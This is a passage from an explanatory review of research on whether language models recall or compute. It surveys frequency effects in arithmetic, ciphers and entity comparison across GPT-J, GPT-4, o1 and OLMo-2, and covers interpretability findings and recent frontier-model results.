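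The researchers tested GPT-4 on 1,000 random two-digit additions in each of five bases. In the unusual bases, they chose only problems for which the ordinary base-10 answer would be wrong. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Request to work step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
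| Step by step, with 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

To check that GPT-4 understood the bases, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes after a given number. It got at least 90% of these questions right in every base, so misunderstanding the instructions cannot explain most of the errors.

This test answers the objection about difficulty better than the 2022 study did. Wu and colleagues admit that they have no objective measure of difficulty, and that someone could call base 11 harder because it has an extra digit, or base 9 harder because its sums are longer on average. But sums in base 8 are longer still, and GPT-4 did far better in base 8 than in base 9. The pattern of errors matches how common the bases are, since 8 and 16 are relatively common and 9 and 11 are rare. The choice of problems did make the base-9 set harder in one way, because every problem in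 it needs a carry. But carrying was not an obstacle for GPT-4 in base 10, where it made no mistakes when not asked to show steps.

For programming, the team invented a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Item 4 of the string "qrstu" is therefore "u" in Python but "t" in the invented language. The team asked GPT-4 what short programs would output, using 113 cases in which the two rules give different results. When asked to work step by step, GPT-4 got 73.5% right in ordinary Python and 24.8% in the invented language.

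A difference in difficulty is harder to rule out here. Counting from 1 is no harder in itself, and real languages such as R do it. But the programs came from a collection written for ordinary Python, where each has a sensible purpose, and many of them presumably do something odd when counting starts at 1. The researchers hid the functions' names and descriptions, but a model could still recognize a familiar program from its code and predict the result. In the invented language, it would have to follow the code line by line. The gap may therefore partly come from losing a useful clue, although a model that relied on that clue was not fully carrying out the procedure.

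*Embers of Autoregression*, the 2023 preprint that also tested counting, includes a comparison closer to the original multiplication problems. Its researchers asked GPT-4 to apply one of two formulas to whole numbers up to 999:

f(x) = (9/5)x + 32 and g(x) = (7/5)x + 31.

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common in text. The second has no special use. For x = 328, the correct answers are 622.4 and 490.2. GPT-4 got the first right but answered 457.6 for the second. Over the whole test, it got 33% right with the common formula and 0% with the rare one. The common formula might simply have produced more common answers, so the researchers ran a second version in which both formulas had the same set of correct answers. GPT-4 then got 44% right with the common formula and 0% with the rare one.

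Both formulas require multiplying by a single digit, dividing by 5 and adding a two-digit number, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. The first version also used the same values of x for both formulas, so the frequency of that operand did not differ between them. But the test does not show whether GPT-4 recalled the answers or applied a practised method. Text for international readers often gives a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so GPT-4 could have memorized many of the pairs.

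A cipher test in the same preprint separates frequency from difficulty more convincingly. Decoding a shift cipher means moving every letter back through the alphabet by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. By any sensible measure, a shift of 2 should not be much harder than a shift of 1 or 3. In a large sample of web text, the three most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13, and these were the only ones GPT-4 decoded at all well.

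McCoy, Yao and colleagues published a revised version the following year, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, with three more models. They found that Anthropic's Claude 3 could decode some of the rare shifts, which they take as a sign of a more general method, but it was still especially accurate at a shift of 13, the most common one. The group later tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

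McCoy and colleagues also separate the frequency of a task from the frequency of its input, and the 2022 study measured the latter. In most of their tasks, common inputs gave little or no advantage. The clear exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, which requires a model to have seen the particular name and date. They cite the 2022 arithmetic result as another case where the input matters a great deal. On their account, input frequency matters when a model's ability to handle an input depends on experience with that input. GPT-J's multiplication would then be more like recalling a birthday than decoding a cipher. This fits Mitchell's reading, although McCoy and colleagues do not consider that common numbers may be easier to multiply.

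### The case for a partly general skill

The same experiments also suggest that the skill is not purely memorized. GPT-4 got 38.6% of base-9 additions right when it worked step by step, although random guessing would almost never give the right answer and the base-10 answer was always wrong. With sixteen examples it got 88.4% right. It could hardly have learned addition from sixteen examples, so it must have adapted something it already knew. Wu and colleagues agree that some of the skill transfers. They also found that models which did well on an ordinary task usually did well on the unfamiliar version, and they describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

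Results on longer sums support the same view. GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit additions right in base 10, compared with 14.6% in base 9. Its accuracy in base 10 fell slowly as the numbers grew longer, which Wu and colleagues see as a sign of memorization. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized most of their sums. It may have memorized the sums of single digits and used a general method to combine them, as people do when they add on paper.

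People also reason better about familiar things, which psychologists call a content effect. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4 whether a conclusion followed from a set of statements. Working step by step, GPT-4 was right in 98.8% of cases. When the researchers rewrote the statements to contradict common sense, without changing the logic, its accuracy fell to 82.7%. If content effects don't show that people are unable to reason, it is not obvious why a similar drop should show that a model is.

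Mitchell accepts the comparison but replies that people can, at least in some cases, set the content aside when they have the time and a reason to. Wu and colleagues similarly think people might do worse on unfamiliar versions under time pressure, but not necessarily with enough time to think and revise. This is a reasonable guess about addition in base 9, where a careful person with paper could check every carry. GPT-4 had room to write out its steps and still made many mistakes. But neither Wu and colleagues nor McCoy and colleagues tested people, and McCoy and colleagues say they therefore cannot make strong claims about how people and models differ.

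## 2024 to 2026: causes, internal methods and newer models

Razeghi and colleagues recommended experiments that change the training data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, but their models compared countries, people and other entities instead of doing arithmetic.

A typical question is whether France or Brazil has the larger area. Brazil is about fifteen times as large, but "France" occurs 211.5 million times in the corpus the researchers used and "Brazil" only 67.3 million times. If the question lists France first, a model that always picks the more common name and a model that always picks the first name will both answer France, but only the second will switch to Brazil when the order is reversed. The researchers could tell these strategies apart by asking about many pairs in both orders.

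To do so, they fitted a formula that predicts the model's choice:

p = σ(b + w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂))

Here p is the probability that the model picks the first name, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The n terms count how often each name has occurred in training so far, the v terms are the true values (such as areas), and b captures any preference for the first or second position. The researchers refitted the formula three times, leaving out a different part each time. The part whose removal worsened the predictions most was the model's dominant strategy at that point in training.

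### Changing how often names occur

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on text from the public corpus of OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Models this small did not learn from ordinary text how to compare countries, so the researchers added sentences that state correct comparisons in the test's wording.

When these sentences made up 0.1% of the training text, the models went through three phases. They first picked the more common country, a tendency that peaked at about step 200 and faded by step 1,000. They then chose mainly by position. From about step 2,500, the countries' actual areas increasingly determined their answers. When the added sentences made up 0.01% of the text or were left out, the models kept choosing by position. At 1%, they skipped the position phase and learned the correct comparison within the first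 1,000 steps. The share of added sentences barely affected the first phase.

The researchers then kept the added sentences at 0.1% and changed how evenly the country names occurred. The most common country occurred 6,800 times as often as the least common one in the most uneven version, and 11 times as often in the most even version. Evening out the country names in the ordinary text greatly weakened the frequency phase, and evening them out in the added sentences as well almost eliminated it. The models trained on the most even version also learned the correct comparison earliest. In another task, which compared people's birth years, evenness in the added sentences mattered more than evenness in the ordinary text.

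Brazil is larger than France whichever version of the training text a model learns from, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain these differences. The 2022 study had no such control. In the newer study, however, the researchers could only even out how often the names appeared by choosing different documents, for example fewer about American politics and more about Madagascar, and they acknowledge that these changes of topic may have affected the results.

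Some of the frequency bias also outlasted the first phase. Late in training on uneven text, the small models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more common country. In a separate run, the researchers left a fifth of the country pairs out of the added sentences, and the model eventually relied on area about as much for these pairs as for the others. It had therefore generalized rather than only memorized comparisons, possibly by learning a ranking of countries from the remaining pairs.

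It is uncertain how far this applies to GPT-J's multiplication. In the comparison task, the common name is itself a possible answer, so a preference for it helps on some questions and hurts on others. In multiplication, 24 is an operand and the answer is 432, so a preference for outputting "24" would not help. The finding that uneven frequencies delayed the correct method is more relevant, because it shows that frequency can affect both how well a model learns a task and which answer it guesses. But the researchers did not test whether the models learned the areas of rare countries later than those of common ones, which would be the closest equivalent to the 2022 result.

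### The same phases in OLMo-2

Chan and colleagues next examined checkpoints of four OLMo-2 models, which were trained on natural text without added comparisons. The table gives their results for comparing countries by area, where guessing would give 50%.

| OLMo-2 model | Accuracy after 17 billion tokens | Accuracy at end of main pretraining | When the correct method appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
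| 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 60.9% | Never |
| 7 billion | 68.0% | 64.7% | Never |
| 13 billion | 68.2% | 74.4% | About 1 trillion tokens |
| 32 billion | 61.5% | 84.5% | About 400 billion tokens |

The two smaller models were slightly less accurate at the end of training than after 17 billion tokens. Large countries tend to be mentioned more often than small ones, so a model can score well above chance by favoring common names, without having learned any areas. This probably explains much of the early accuracy.

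The researchers tested the largest model on nine comparisons, including the box office takings of films and the founding years of universities. They asked each in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller", which made 18 variants. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the dominant influence in 15 of them, including eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value. The more common name is usually wrong in those nine, so partial knowledge of the right answers cannot explain the preference for it.

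In OLMo-2, however, the researchers only observed these phases and did not retrain the large models on evened-out text. Their evidence that frequency causes the first phase therefore comes only from models with 163 million parameters. The phases come in a similar order at 32 billion parameters, so the same cause is plausible there, but models of different sizes could go through similar phases for different reasons.

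### How models produce an answer

Researchers can also study whether models recall or calculate by tracing answers back to the training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For 80 questions per model, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Half the questions asked for facts, and half required simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, and many of them explained how to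 calculate a slope or contained code for it. This suggests that the models had learned procedures from the documents instead of storing answers. But Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, while the 2022 gap came largely from multiplication problems that GPT-J got wrong. They also examined only a sample of the training text, and they do not deny that reasoning may depend on the text's statistics.

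Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four models, including GPT-J, and found that a small share of the models' neurons (individual units of the network) performs most of the arithmetic computation. Many of these neurons implement a simple heuristic. When Meta's Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to features such as an even operand or a particular last digit. The model outputs the correct answer, 158, because many heuristics raise its score. Switching off the neurons relevant to a problem made the models much less accurate. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. However, heuristics and algorithms are not sharply distinct. Three rules that raise the scores of answers from 150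 to 180, answers ending in 8 and answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would together single out 158. A large enough set of accurate rules could therefore work for every problem.

Neither group measured the effect of number frequency, but these heuristics suggest how GPT-J could calculate and still do better with common numbers. When Llama 3 8B made mistakes, it had relevant heuristics, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker than for problems it got right. Training adjusts a model's parameters a little with each piece of text, so heuristics that involve common numbers probably get more adjustment. The heuristics for 24 × 18 might then rank 432 just ahead of the other candidates, while those for 23 × 18 rank 414 just behind 462. The model would then get the first problem right and the second wrong, even if it had memorized neither product. The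 same thing could happen if 23 × 18 were simply harder for these heuristics, so this explanation does not settle whether frequency or difficulty causes the gap.

### Models that reason step by step

GPT-J had to give its answer immediately. A model that writes out its working can split 23 × 18 into 20 × 18 plus 3 × 18, which are easier and use numbers that are more common. This might reduce the effect of term frequency on accuracy.

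OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released as a preview in September 2024, allowed an early test of this idea. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it tasks from their earlier "Embers of Autoregression" study, including the common temperature formula and its rare counterpart. GPT-4 had done far better with the common formula, but o1 scored about the same on both and used almost the same number of tokens for each. It also did about equally well on common and rare versions of four other tasks.

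These equal scores could hide a difference, because o1 was close to 100% on some of the tasks. When forming acronyms, for example, it scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, but the second version took far more tokens. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse order. It was also better at decoding a cipher with the common shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, unless the decoded sentence was very probable.

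The probability of the answer still strongly affected o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The decoding method is the same for both, so this is good evidence that training a model to reason did not remove the influence of common text. But this result concerns the probability of the output, whereas the main result of Razeghi et al. (2022) concerned the frequency of an operand.

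*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much larger drops in accuracy in a weaker model, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It tested the model on ordinary tasks and on versions with rarer content or an unusual format. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Ordinary, with steps | Rare, with steps | Ordinary, answer only | Rare, answer only |
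|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 82.0 | 25.6 | – | – |
| Calculating a formula | 89.8 | 39.3 | 33.3 | 11.3 |
| Counting items in a list | 43.1 | 19.2 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| Capitalizing book titles | 26.7 | 53.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that working in steps widens the accuracy gap between ordinary and rare versions. For formulas, the gap was 50.5 points with steps and 22.0 without. But without steps the model scored only 33.3% on the ordinary formulas, so the gap could not have exceeded 33.3 points. Its accuracy on the rare formulas was 44% of its accuracy on the ordinary ones with steps and 34% without, so the steps helped with both versions.

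The rare versions were also harder. For some word problems, the researchers multiplied each number by a prime between 10 and 30 and added another prime, which could turn 7 into 13 × 7 + 17 = 108. For others, they divided the numbers by 100 or wrote them in base 2. The rare lists used for counting were also longer. The drop from 82.0% to 25.6% therefore combines the effects of rarity and difficulty, a problem the 2022 study also had.

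Li and colleagues also tried to identify which tokens came from memorization. At each point in the model's answer, they took the 20 most probable next tokens and checked whether the more probable ones also followed the immediately preceding words more often in the training corpus. They made similar comparisons with words in the question and in earlier parts of the answer. The immediately preceding words had the strongest association for 67% of the wrong tokens in ordinary word problems and 47% in the rare versions.

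This does not mean that memorization caused 67% of the errors. The method labels a token by its strongest association, even if all its associations are weak, and a language model's predictions normally follow common word sequences to some extent. The scores did help to locate mistakes. In steps that contained an error, the token with the highest score was wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. The counts are also somewhat uncertain, because Li and colleagues took them from Dolma 1.7, whereas Chan and colleagues give OLMo-mix-1124 as the main training corpus for OLMo-2.

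### Frontier models and closed training data

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than o1 or OLMo 2 and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is computationally intractable. Aaronson (2026, *The Mathocalypse*) reports that the proof comes with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, at first found much of the text unclear. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The two proofs establish different lower bounds (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic's models also proved the Generalized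 Riemann Hypothesis that month, as Aaronson reported in the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models could not have recalled them. Current language models therefore do more than repeat their training text. But the proofs do not show whether the same models are equally reliable with common and rare numbers. A system can fail many times before it finds a correct proof, and one is enough, whereas the performance gap concerns how often a model is right across many similar problems.

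Outsiders cannot calculate this gap for the leading models, because the companies that make them do not publish their training text. Researchers can measure these models' accuracy on different numbers, but can only estimate the numbers' frequencies from public text. The advice to interpret scores in light of training data has therefore been easiest to follow for open models. Li and colleagues got their counts from Infini-gram, a search tool that lets anyone look up how often a phrase occurs in some open corpora. In 2025, they knew of only two model families with fully open and indexed training data, OLMo and Pythia.

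Researchers can test a model's consistency without its training text. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and related versions. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The questions are also not a typical sample, because the researchers built them from ones that at least one model had already got wrong.

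The exam includes some basic arithmetic, but visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam can show that a model solves one version of a problem and fails another, as when GPT-J solved 24 × 18 but failed 23 × 18, but not whether the failed version was rarer in training. Researchers could check this for GPT-J only because the Pile was public.
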